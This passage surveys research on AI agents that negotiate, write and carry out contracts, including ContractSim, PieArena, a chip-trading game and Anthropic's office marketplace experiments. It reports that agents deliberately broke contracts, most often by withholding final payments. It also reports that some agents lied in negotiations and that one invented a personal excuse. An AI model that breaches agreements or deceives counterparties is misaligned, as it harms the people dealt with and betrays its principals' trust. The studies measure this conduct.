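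Other tests of recent models are less encouraging. In the rebuilt AgenticPay test (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *From Chats to Markets*), the contracts that agents agreed created on average 67% of the maximum joint surplus with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of the five models, and 57% with InternVL3-38B, the worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to an efficient contract in 21.2% of its deals and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. At most 8.9% of any model's deals were both close to efficient and reasonably fair. The agents wrote down a guess about the other side before each message. When the researchers removed this step for Qwen3-VL-32B, its score in one-to-one negotiations fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100, so thinking about the other side seems to help a little.

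Tabacof and Joglekar tested newer models, without extra training, in negotiations over seven to ten terms. They scored contracts on the same scale as the car purchase and showed each agent its own weights. Joint welfare averaged 1.175 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the seller and 1.211 with GPT-5.6-Terra. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 averaged 1.197 against the same buyers, so a much larger model wasn't clearly better at finding trades. All three figures are above the 1.148 of the fully informed Qwen3 agents, but the newer models may not be better at trading, because this study's method of drawing weights tends to concentrate importance in a few terms, which makes good trades easier to spot. The researchers also didn't calculate the best possible contracts, so it's unclear how much value the agents missed.

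More haggling doesn't necessarily uncover more trades. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiated a hiring contract under a time limit. The contract's average combined value to the two sides fell from 20,088 points in the first offers to 19,476 at the end, so the agents were not improving it as they talked. This is weak evidence, because most of the negotiations ran out of time and the first offers may already have been close to the best possible.

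The number of terms probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. Agents in the supply-contract study had only a quantity and a payment to settle, and they captured 95% of the possible profit. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues also found fairly efficient contracts when nothing about the future was uncertain. But the small Llama models in Albayaydh and Zhao's two-item task often did little better than an even split, so the strength of the model and the clarity of its instructions must matter too. Running the same models on the car purchase twice, once with three groups of priorities and once with exact weights, would show how much of the problem comes from missing information.

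Warm agents in the prompt-writing competition created more value when several terms were open to trade, but *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to warm agents reaching deals more often.

### Letting a program search

A program can do much of this work without a language model. Given the principal's valuations, it can score all 3,125 contracts in Li and colleagues' test almost instantly and list those good enough to offer. *ASTRA* (2025) describes an agent that uses a tool to optimise its offers in this way. The agent's offers stayed close to the efficient contracts, while its partner, a language model with only a prompt, often made offers that were further away.

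The program still needs to know what the other side wants. A neutral mediator could help if both sides were willing to confide in it. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) found that AI mediators suggested more trade-offs than human mediators did. They also seemed to produce larger joint gains in disputes with more room for trades, though that result was only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

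Without a mediator, an agent can learn about the other side's costs by offering it a choice. The buyer in the parts order does equally well from fast delivery with the short warranty at $107 or with the long warranty at $111. If its agent offers both, the seller will take the first. The buyer's agent then knows that the long warranty costs the seller over $4 more than the short one, and neither side has revealed its limit.

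## Can agents write clauses for uncertain events, and do they keep to them?

An agent has much more to work out when valuing a contingency clause than when valuing a price cut. A $5 price cut is worth $5 to the buyer whatever happens later, but the value of a contingency clause depends on how likely the event is and on what each side would do if it happened.

Suppose the agents in the parts order have agreed on fast delivery and the short warranty at $108, but there is a 20% chance that the parts will take 30 days to arrive. Late parts are worth $12 less to the buyer, so the buyer's expected gain falls from $14 to $11.60. The seller has already spent the money on fast delivery and gains $13 either way.

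The buyer's agent could ask for a clause that lets the buyer deduct $10 a unit if the parts are late. The expected deduction is 0.2 × $10 = $2 a unit, so if nothing else changes, the clause has the same average effect as a $2 price cut. The seller could offset it by asking for $110.

But the clause may also change what the seller does. Suppose a better carrier costs $1 more per unit and reduces the chance of a delay to 5%. The seller has no reason to pay for it unless the contract includes the clause, in which case the extra $1 saves the seller $1.50 by cutting the expected deduction from $2 to $0.50.

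| Contract | Chance of delay | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $108, no clause | 20% | $11.60 | $13.00 | $24.60 |
| $108, $10 deduction, usual carrier | 20% | $13.60 | $11.00 | $24.60 |
| $108, $10 deduction, better carrier | 5% | $13.90 | $11.50 | $25.40 |
| $110, $10 deduction, better carrier | 5% | $11.90 | $13.50 | $25.40 |

Both sides prefer the last contract to the first. A $5 deduction wouldn't achieve this, because the better carrier would save the seller only $0.75, too little for the seller to use it. The buyer's agent therefore needs to know roughly what carriers cost to choose a good deduction.

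A clause can also help when the two sides disagree about the risk. If the buyer thinks a delay is 40% likely and the seller thinks it is 10% likely, the buyer values the $10 deduction at $4 and the seller expects it to cost $1. Although at least one of them is wrong about the odds, both would agree to add the deduction in return for a $2.50 price increase.

These sums assume that the seller ships the parts and the buyer pays for them. Neither is certain once the contract is signed.

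### A test that runs for eleven weeks

Sajja and Zimmermann built ContractSim to test whether agents can write a contract for an uncertain future and then carry it out. In the main version, a customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, all with high reasoning effort.

The customer and the caterer have up to 50 rounds to agree on a contract written in ordinary prose. The contract then runs for eleven weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in the five even-numbered ones. The customer has $200 to spend and needs at least one of each dish in every delivery. Only the caterer knows the ingredient prices and the supply risks.

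The six environments combine three levels of uncertainty with two levels of wealth. In the wealthier environments, the customer values the dishes more and the caterer starts with $40 instead of $20. At the highest level of uncertainty, ingredient prices change between deliveries, up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil, and the caterer receives between half and all of the ingredients it pays for.

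This uncertainty removes most of the surplus. One pizza, one pasta and one soup together need two units each of mozzarella, basil and tomato, which cost $8 when nothing is uncertain. At the highest level of uncertainty, a caterer with an empty store has to order four units of each to be sure of getting two, at an average cost of $24. The less wealthy customer values the three dishes at $21 and the wealthier one at $35. Leftovers make later deliveries cheaper, so a deal can still work for the less wealthy customer, but the margin is small.

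To score the contracts, Gemini 3.6 Flash translated each one into data: three prices, fifteen delivery quantities, six payments and any contingency clauses. It recognised four kinds of clause:

- **Substitution** lets the caterer replace one dish with others of equal value.
- **Rollover** adds missing dishes to the next delivery.
- **Deduction** reduces the next payment by the price of the missing dishes.
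- **Termination** lets one side stop for good after the other breaks the contract.

The translator had to leave a field blank if the text was unclear, but it filled every required field in all 1,403 proposals. The researchers checked the 159 final contracts by hand and found no translation errors. For each week, a separate program then found the caterer's most profitable purchases that left at least a 95% chance of fulfilling the contract. From these it calculated what the contract was worth to each side if both kept to it.

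### The contracts the agents wrote

The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Of those contracts, 84.9% benefited both sides, and the other 24 left at least one side worse off than no deal. Only 77.4% of the 159 contracts had at least a 95% chance of being fulfilled, even with a caterer that planned its purchases as well as the program did.

Agents mostly failed to write contracts that benefited both sides when uncertainty was high. Sajja and Zimmermann tested all nine pairings of customer and supplier models in each environment and averaged the results of three contracts per pairing. With little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings benefited both sides on average. With high uncertainty, seven of the nine did so in the wealthier environment and three in the other.

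By contrast, older flagship models never accepted an expected loss in the supply-contract study described earlier. This is probably because those agents faced one uncertain number, the level of demand, while a caterer here has to plan five rounds of purchases with changing prices, missing deliveries and spoilage. A line of code can calculate an agent's gain from a simple price, but the caterer would need a simulation, which the researchers didn't provide.

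None of the 159 contracts contained a contingency clause. This may be partly because the prompts told the agents to negotiate prices, quantities and payments, and to state the exact payment for each week. The prompts also ruled out refunds and renegotiation. An agent could reasonably conclude that deductions were not allowed.

The researchers therefore reran the negotiations with a line in the prompt suggesting that the agents consider contingency clauses. The agents then wrote some, but the clauses did little to make the contracts more reliable. This result is better evidence of a weakness in the models, because the researchers calculated that well-chosen clauses could give both sides more at the same level of reliability.

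A badly chosen clause can make a contract worse. To prepare contracts for the next stage of the test, the researchers added clauses to 30 good contracts without changing the prices. In nine of them, adding only a deduction clause left at least one side worse off than with no deal. The same would happen in the parts order if the seller accepted a large deduction without raising its price.

A simple program that followed the concession formula from earlier reached better contracts than the models did, and its lead grew as uncertainty increased. It used a crude method in which the customer's side assumed that every promised dish would arrive, and the caterer's side used average prices and ignored spoilage. Each side made 10,000 random changes to the other's last offer and proposed one that met its current target. The program conceded quickly, giving up 63% of the distance to its limit in the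 first tenth of the negotiation.

However, the comparison favours the program. The researchers ran it many times with different minimum demands and plotted only the best contracts that had at least a 95% chance of fulfilment. For the models, they plotted the average of all three contracts from each pairing. The result shows that a simple method could produce good contracts, but not how much better the program would do than the models in a typical negotiation.

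### Turning down the better offer

Sajja and Zimmermann also counted how often an agent passed over a workable offer and later agreed to a contract that was worse for it. They call this acceptance regret. In the parts order, this would happen if a buyer refused fast delivery at $108 and later accepted the same package at $111.

Depending on the model, customers had acceptance regret in 0% to 27.8% of their agreements and suppliers in 13.7% to 31.5%. Some regret is normal in bargaining, because an agent that holds out for more will sometimes fail to get it. But each of these contracts contained 24 numbers, so an agent could easily miss that a new version was worse than an old one. Telling the agents never to accept a contract worse than an earlier offer had no significant effect, which suggests that they often couldn't tell when a contract was worse. A program that could value the contracts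 would solve this by saving the best earlier offer and having the agent propose it again.

Suppliers' proposals were also feasible less often, between 69.0% and 88.7% of the time, compared with at least 96.5% for customers. Most of the infeasible proposals cost more than $200, and the supplier didn't know the customer's budget, so this gap is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

### How often agents broke their contracts

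For the second stage, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves and gave them to fresh agents to carry out, so that no agent started with a worse contract because it had negotiated badly. The other party was a program that kept to the contract until the agent broke it, then stopped paying or delivering.

| Model | Role | Broke the contract first | Share of breaches that were deliberate | Average gain |
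|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Customer | 27.2% | 89.6% | $147 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Customer | 44.4% | 96.3% | $156 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Customer | 90.0% | 94.9% | $166 |
| Contract-keeping program | Customer | 0% | – | $144 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Supplier | 41.7% | 89.3% | $54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Supplier | 16.1% | 27.6% | $41 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Supplier | 28.9% | 50.0% | $55 |
| Contract-keeping program | Supplier | 2.8% | – | $49 |

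GPT-5.6-Sol usually waited until the caterer had delivered everything and then withheld the final payment. It earned about $22 more this way than the program that always paid. Claude Opus 5 broke the contract more often as a supplier. In one example, it delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then stopped.

To find out which breaches were deliberate, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read the agents' reasoning. On average across the three models, it labeled 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' as deliberate. Most of the suppliers' other breaches were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients, and a few came from misreading the contract. These labels are preliminary, because one model assigned them in a single pass. They also leave out 63 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 162 breaches as a customer, because those had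 no usable reasoning.

The payment schedules made some of these breaches very tempting. In one test contract, the caterer owed two of each dish in all five deliveries, for a total of $180. The customer paid $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. After the fourth payment, the caterer had received $173 and still owed two deliveries, whose ingredients would cost about $48 at average prices. If it stopped there, it would lose $7 in payments but save most of the $48. The customer had a smaller temptation at the end, when it owed $6 and the caterer had nothing left to withhold.

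That contract also had a deduction clause, but the deduction couldn't exceed the next payment. If the caterer missed its fourth delivery, worth $36, the deduction could be at most $1. Spreading the payments more evenly would do more to prevent a breach than adding another clause, although a caterer with little cash needs some money in advance.

The models broke contracts about as often when the chance of fulfilment was 95% as when it was 55%, and contingency clauses didn't reduce breaches either. The lack of improvement makes sense for customers, who only had to pay money they already had, but is more surprising for suppliers. The published results combine the three models, so they could hide an improvement in Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose breaches as a supplier were mostly planning failures.

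The agents were better at protecting themselves. When the other side never paid or delivered, they nearly always stopped too, though some were slow to do so. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $19.60 on ingredients before it stopped, Gemini 3.6 Flash lost $11.40, and GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing.

### What an instruction can change

Breach rates fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when one sentence was added to the prompt telling agents to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally or warning them that a breach might lose them future contracts with the same partner. Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect.

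The agents earned less when they kept the contract. Customers' gains fell towards those of the contract-keeping program, and suppliers' gains fell well below the program's. So the suppliers planned worse than the program, and had made up for it by breaking contracts.

Each agent played only one contract, and the warning about future contracts was just a sentence in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to being told about repeat business, but not how they would behave over a real series of contracts, where an agent might learn that its partner rarely punishes small breaches.

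### Why keep a contract at all?

If breaking a contract pays, why should a rational agent keep it? Sajja and Zimmermann give two arguments, and the more familiar one is repeat business. Let *R* be an agent's gain when both sides keep the contract, *T* its gain when it cheats a partner who keeps it, and *P* its gain when both cheat. Suppose both sides refuse to cooperate ever again after a breach. Keeping the contract is then the better choice if

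δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where δ is how much the next contract counts compared with the present one.

A buyer in the parts order that took delivery without paying would gain $122 instead of $14. With *P* at zero, it should pay only if δ is at least 108/122, or about 0.89. GPT-5.6-Sol's breaches as a customer were much less profitable, raising its average gain from about $144 to $166. By the same formula, such breaches stop being worthwhile once δ reaches about 0.13, so even a modest chance of repeat business should deter them.

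Their other argument applies to a single contract. If the seller could foresee that the buyer wouldn't pay, it would refuse to sign, and the buyer would get nothing instead of $14. The buyer therefore does better if it decides in advance to pay and sticks to that decision after the parts arrive. Philosophers call this resolute choice. The argument only works if the seller knows the buyer's plan, which the paper considers reasonable if the seller has seen the buyer's past conduct or can simulate its behaviour.

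This argument does not cover small breaches. If the buyer planned to underpay by $5, the seller would still gain $8 and would sign anyway. Late breaches are also hard to punish within the contract, because the victim has already done its part. The paper acknowledges both limits. GPT-5.6-Sol tends to withhold the last payment, a breach that is late and often small, so resolute choice gives it little reason to stop. Stopping it would take an outside penalty, such as losing repeat business or being taken to court.

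### Did the agents just follow orders?

An obvious objection to these results is that the agents were following instructions. They were prompted to perform the contract "in a way that maximizes your private utility", and a customer that withheld its final payment was doing so. The game had no court and no reputation to lose, so the only penalty for a breach was the other side's refusal to continue. The large effect of one added sentence also suggests that the models could have kept most of the contracts all along.

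But the instructions only partly explain the breaches. All three models had the same customer prompt, and their breach rates ranged from 27% to 90%. The story also affected how often agents breached. The researchers rewrote the catering environment as a hotel-cleaning contract and as an AI-hosting contract, keeping the same rules but making all sums of money 100 or 1,000 times larger. Averaged over both roles and every type of opponent, Claude Opus 5's rate of unprovoked breach was 32% in catering, 44% in cleaning and 57% in hosting. GPT-5.6-Sol's rose from 58% to 70%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's barely changed. An agent that only calculated the most profitable action would have behaved the same way in all three environments.

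The objection also matters less to a principal than to a researcher. A firm that tells its agent to get the best possible result probably doesn't want it to leave a supplier unpaid, since the supplier could sue. The firm should tell the agent in the prompt to keep its contracts, and have ordinary software make the payments when due.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when software carries out the agreement. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each move. One has mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, so they often need to pay for each other's moves. Without a contract, they can promise to do this, but nothing makes them keep the promise. In that setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises, GPT-4.1 broke 23% and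 Qwen3-30B broke 94%. These figures include promises that an agent could not keep because it had run out of chips.

In some games, the agents could first negotiate a contract listing which squares each would pay for. One version stored the contract as JSON, and a program transferred the chips automatically. Another left it as prose, and a language model decided before each move whether the contract covered it. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, the results were:

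| Contract | Games in which both agents finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| JSON, enforced by a program | 79% |
| Prose, interpreted by a language model | 46% |

Surprisingly, agents did worse with a prose contract than with no contract. The terms weren't the reason, because prose and JSON contracts both covered about 1.3 squares per agent. Each agent needed two, so the agents still had to trade after signing. They proposed 3.0 further trades per game with a JSON contract, but only 1.4 with a prose contract. When agents with prose contracts refused to trade, they usually said the contract already covered what they needed. A JSON list may have made it easier to see which squares were missing.

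The automatic contracts mainly helped weaker agents. On boards where only one agent could finish alone, the weaker agent's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger agent's didn't change significantly. Wyse and colleagues tested six older or smaller models, each playing against itself, mostly once per board. Newer models could behave quite differently.

In the parts order, a program could hold the buyer's money and release it when the carrier confirms delivery, minus $10 a unit if the parts are late. This would prevent non-payment and arguments over the deduction, because a program can check a delivery date. It couldn't check whether the parts were well made, just as dataspace software can't check whether a company deletes data when its contract says it must.

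### Revising legal clauses in successive drafts

Most business contracts are longer than anything in these tests, and lawyers negotiate them by sending edited drafts back and forth. Researchers have measured parts of this process, such as spotting a bad edit or rewriting a clause.

Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, worked with Con Edison, a New York utility. They took most of their data from the tracked edits in 20 contracts that the company had already negotiated. They labelled the earlier wording of a clause unacceptable if someone had edited it, and labelled a clause acceptable if it differed from the company's template but nobody had changed it. With a few examples from the company, this gave them 287 acceptable and 143 unacceptable revisions.

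Llama 3.1 8B, without special training, sorted 65.7% of these revisions correctly, slightly less than the 66.7% it would have scored by calling every revision acceptable. A classifier trained on about 27,000 artificial examples scored 84.7%. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers used the real revisions to decide which artificial examples to keep.

They then had Llama rewrite the unacceptable clauses. Without training, 59% to 68% of its rewrites passed a classifier's check, depending on how many examples Llama saw, and about 81% to 82% passed after training. But the same classifier had rewarded the model during training, so the model may have learned which wording the classifier accepts. Nobody tested whether a lawyer on the other side would accept the new clauses.

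Repeated drafting seems to help. In *RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B revised privacy policies, non-disclosure agreements, merger agreements and other contracts with known risks, and GPT-5 judged how many of the risks each revision fixed. A single attempt fixed 70.8%. When the model criticised and revised its own work several times, this rose to 79.6%. Using separate agents to list the risks, rewrite the text and check it raised the figure to 84.2%, so most of the improvement came from repetition.

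All three agents had the same goal, although Xu and colleagues describe this process as a game. In a real negotiation, a clause that removes a risk for the buyer often moves it to the seller, whose lawyer then changes the clause back. Neither study had two agents with opposing interests revise the same draft, so there is no agreement rate for this kind of bargaining and no measure of who gains from it.

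Such a test would also need a way to judge the final text, since two agents can agree on a clause that doesn't work. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) proposes a checklist of 34 ways a model's clauses can fail, across 22 types of clause. One example is a liability cap that leaves out exceptions the law requires. A court might refuse to enforce that cap even if both agents accepted it and held identical records of it.

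## How do agents compare with human negotiators, and how do they do for real people?

Almost all the agents described so far bargained with other language models or with fixed programs. Only a few studies have had agents negotiate with people or trade things that people own.

### Business students against GPT-5

*PieArena*, one of those studies, first appeared in February 2026 and takes its cases from an MBA negotiation course. Each side gets private instructions listing its preferences, what it can get elsewhere and any deal-breakers. They then exchange messages for up to six rounds, and a fixed formula converts the final contract into a payoff for each side.

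The researchers collected 167 sessions from students at the end of the course. In 23 sessions, two students negotiated a job offer with each other. In 89, a student sold a property to GPT-5, and in the other 55, a student and GPT-5 negotiated a second job offer. Participation counted towards the students' grades, and closing a deal gave them a chance to win $200.

| Exercise against GPT-5 | Terms | Sessions | Deals | Students' share of surplus | GPT-5's share |
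|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property sale | 1 | 89 | 82 | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Job offer | 7 | 55 | 51 | 53.8% | 46.2% |

The shares cover only a subset of the completed deals (68 property sales and 40 job offers), chosen so that each side spoke first equally often.

In the property sale, the two sides had a surplus of $200,000 to divide, and GPT-5 got $120,551 of it on average. It beat the students both on its own (58% of the surplus) and with the tracking and planning system described earlier (62%). The difference between 58% and 62% could be due to chance.

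The students always played the seller and GPT-5 always played the buyer, so GPT-5's apparently clear win may partly reflect its role. If the case favours the buyer, an equally skilled human buyer might also have got 60%. In another price negotiation in the benchmark, between a homeowner and a contractor, the researchers' estimates imply that one role gets about 62% when both agents are equally skilled. No students played the property sale against each other, so there is no human buyer's result to compare with GPT-5's.

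In the job-offer exercise, students and GPT-5 each played both roles. The students had just had a lesson on trading across terms, and GPT-5 had the planning system. The students' lead could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but their true average share could be anywhere from 44.5% to 62.9%, so GPT-5 might be slightly better than the students or a good deal worse. The researchers conclude only that they found no evidence of a medium or large difference.

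### What "MBA-level" means

The paper's title describes language models' performance as "MBA-level", a label that fits the course better than the students. Only 42 of the 89 property sellers and 24 of the 55 job negotiators said they were in an MBA programme. Most of the others studied another business subject, and some didn't answer.

The human negotiators were also students rather than professionals. *PieArena* cites a 2011 study by Uta Herbst and Sabine Schwarz, which found that professional negotiators did not significantly outperform students with some training. That makes the use of students somewhat less worrying, but professionals spend weeks preparing for big deals and draw on contacts and past dealings, none of which matters in six rounds of written messages.

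GPT-5 was the only model that negotiated with people. For the other models, the closest comparison is the job-offer exercise described earlier, where each model played against a copy of itself. Pairs of students created 87.4% of the maximum surplus in that exercise. Without the planning system, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, and six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, did significantly worse. With the system, no model did significantly worse than the students.

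Those averages leave out negotiations that failed, though. Counting failures as zero gives a different picture:

| Model | Deals alone | Deals with system | Surplus alone | Surplus with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 91% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 76% | 90% |
| Grok 3 | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 81% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 75% | 52% |

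Claude Opus 4.5 still did better with the system. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote better contracts with it but failed to complete eight, so it did much worse overall. Grok 3 also did worse, but the drop was smaller and could be due to chance. A deal counted only if both sides' final records matched exactly, so some of the incomplete deals may have been clerical failures. A principal would still have had no contract in those cases.

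### How the ranking works

The benchmark ranks 13 models by having them negotiate with each other. Every pair negotiated 12 times in each of three cases, swapping roles halfway, so each model completed 432 negotiations without the planning system and another 432 with it. Including the screening runs and other tests, the researchers collected more than 25,000 transcripts.

An agent that takes 51% of the surplus has barely won, while one that takes 90% has won easily. A ranking based only on wins and losses would treat the two results the same, so the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the share itself:

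expected share = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = own skill − opponent's skill + order effect + role effect.

The fitted formula predicts that an agent with a skill advantage of 0.3 will get an average of 57% of the surplus in a balanced case. In the homeowner and contractor case, the better role adds 0.47 to that advantage, which raises the predicted share to 68%. In unseen negotiations, the formula predicted shares with about 14% less squared error than the best simpler method the researchers tried.

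Speaking first was a slight disadvantage. Without the planning system, an agent got about 47% against an equally skilled opponent when it spoke first and about 53% when it spoke second. In the supply-contract study, however, buyers did slightly better when they opened, so the effect of the first move seems to depend on the exercise.

The ranking also depends on the kind of negotiation. These are the average shares without the planning system:

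| Model | All cases | Price only | Several terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 63.1% | 55.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.3% | 55.7% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% | 44.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.2% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 52.0% | 46.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in negotiations over several terms but eleventh in those over price alone. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but got 8 points less of the surplus, so GPT-5's results against students may not carry over even to the next model from the same company.

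A principal should care whether an agent reports a contract's value correctly, as well as what share it wins. At the end of each negotiation with several terms, the agents reported what the contract was worth to them. GPT-5.2 was right every time and GPT-4.1 only 5.4% of the time.

Some agents also lied often. A language model given the facts of each case counted about 0.40 false claims per message from Gemini 3 Pro and 0.34 from GPT-5.2, but only 0.06 from Grok 3 Mini. The side that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share, by about 2 points for a typical gap in lying between the two sides. A firm that expects to deal with the same supplier again might not think the extra share worth the risk.

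### A sale that no price can save

The benchmark has a no-deal case, Site Purchase, in which the two sides have conflicting demands that a higher price can't resolve. A developer wants to buy a landmark house from a politically prominent family. The developer must keep its identity and plans secret and be free to rezone the land for commercial use. The family will sell only if the buyer discloses both in advance and the property stays residential permanently.

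The same could happen in the parts order. Suppose the seller forbids resale of its parts, and the buyer is a dealer who plans to resell them. A price of $108 for fast delivery would be within both limits, and a program that checked only the three terms would approve the contract.

The researchers screened 232 models by having each play both sides of Site Purchase six times. Of these, 83 (36%) agreed to a sale at least once, and the other 149 walked away every time. According to the researchers, weaker agents often kept haggling over the price or tried to obscure the conflict with wording that would fail a legal review.

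The published screening results are totals, so they don't show which models failed. Some of the 13 ranked models passed this screen, and others were added later as new releases.

Passing was also not very hard. A model that wrongly agreed 10% of the time would have had a 53% chance of walking away in all six runs. Running out of rounds also counted as no deal, so a model could pass without detecting the conflict.

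### Similar totals, different bargaining

Two negotiators can earn the same amount in very different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and a purpose-built program in a trading game with the same starting positions for all.

Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has its own private value for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. The players take turns proposing trades, such as three green chips for three red ones, for nine turns in total. The other two each accept or decline, and if both accept, one of them, chosen at random, makes the trade. At the end, each player keeps the value it has gained by trading.

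The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games in groups of three. Participants received $4 plus their gains, for an average of $12.24. The researchers then replayed every game with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of Bayesian agents.

A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. When someone accepts or declines a trade, the agent deletes the values that don't fit and adjusts the remaining probabilities. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, assuming the others will accept any trade that benefits them.

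The table shows that calculation for a player who values red chips at $0.80 each and wants three of them on the first turn, when it knows nothing about the other players. The third column assumes that the player who accepts values red chips at $0.30 each.

| Offer for three red chips | Proposer's gain | Accepting player's gain | Chance that someone accepts | Proposer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
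| 2 green | $1.40 | $0.10 | 45% | $0.63 |
| 3 green | $0.90 | $0.60 | 69% | $0.62 |
| 4 green | $0.40 | $1.10 | 86% | $0.35 |

The first two offers are worth almost the same on average, even though the greedy one fails more than half the time, so a researcher who looked only at average gains couldn't tell the two players apart.

The Bayesian agents made the largest gains. In the simplest version of the game, with two colours, they reached 74% of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off. GPT-4o did about as well as people, who did significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Having the models generate several proposals and pick the best one made no significant difference.

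People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, even though chips of different colours were worth different amounts to them, but most of their proposals earned them something. Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, never proposed a trade at a loss and had many proposals rejected. Language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, so the other players usually accepted. Many of these trades earned the models almost nothing, and some lost them money.

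All three players in a game were of the same type, so a model that gave too much away on its own turn could get it back when the other two were equally generous. Against two Bayesian agents, a generous model would probably have fallen well behind. GPT-4o's tie with the human groups therefore doesn't mean that it would do as well as people when playing against them.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and current models are much better at this kind of calculation. But Qian and colleagues also tested two small models released later, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and both failed to make even basic profitable trades.

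### Selling people's belongings

In the business cases and the chip game, the researchers told each player exactly what everything was worth to it. Real principals rarely give their agent a points table, so the agent has to find out what they want.

In Project Deal, the office marketplace from December 2025, Anthropic had Claude interview the 69 participants. In less than ten minutes, each participant told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. These answers went into the prompt for that participant's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend, and a program called on the agents in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents listed more than 500 items.

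Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and belongings. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the assignment was random, Anthropic could measure how much worse people did with a weaker agent.

People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are large relative to the median sale price of $12, and they add up to roughly $14 per person at the real run's average of 5.4 deals. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the price differences may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good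 opportunities.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. People with Haiku rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 69 participants, 28 had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Of these 28, 17 ranked what they had bought and sold in the Opus run higher, and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher.

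That may be true, but 28 people are too few to settle it. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of them had preferred the same model. People may also have cared more about which things they ended up with than about a few dollars.

The participants' instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Some asked their agents to be friendly, while others wanted them to open low and bargain hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude they wanted about $26 more on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the instructions had no significant effect on sellers' prices. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less either.

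This comparison is weaker than the one between models because participants chose their own instructions and Claude judged which ones were aggressive. Anthropic points out that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompts did affect their agents' results. Prompts also affected results in the MIT competition described earlier.

The agents followed some instructions very well. One participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it played the part in every deal, weeping and tipping its hat. In one of those deals, the two sides split the difference and the price of a bike fell from $75 to $65. Other agents made things up. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply by claiming it had been busy moving into a new home.

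Participants liked the experiment overall, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they were trading with colleagues. Strangers might have tried harder to exploit each other's agents, and Anthropic acknowledges that its market was not very competitive.

### What five minutes can tell an agent

Project Deal could show which model got better prices, but not how well an agent understood its owner. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (24 September 2026) tested this understanding directly. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they like to read. Their agents then pitched books and made deals on an open trading floor to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

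Each participant also ranked ten books, and so did their agent. On average, the agent put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as its owner. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation.

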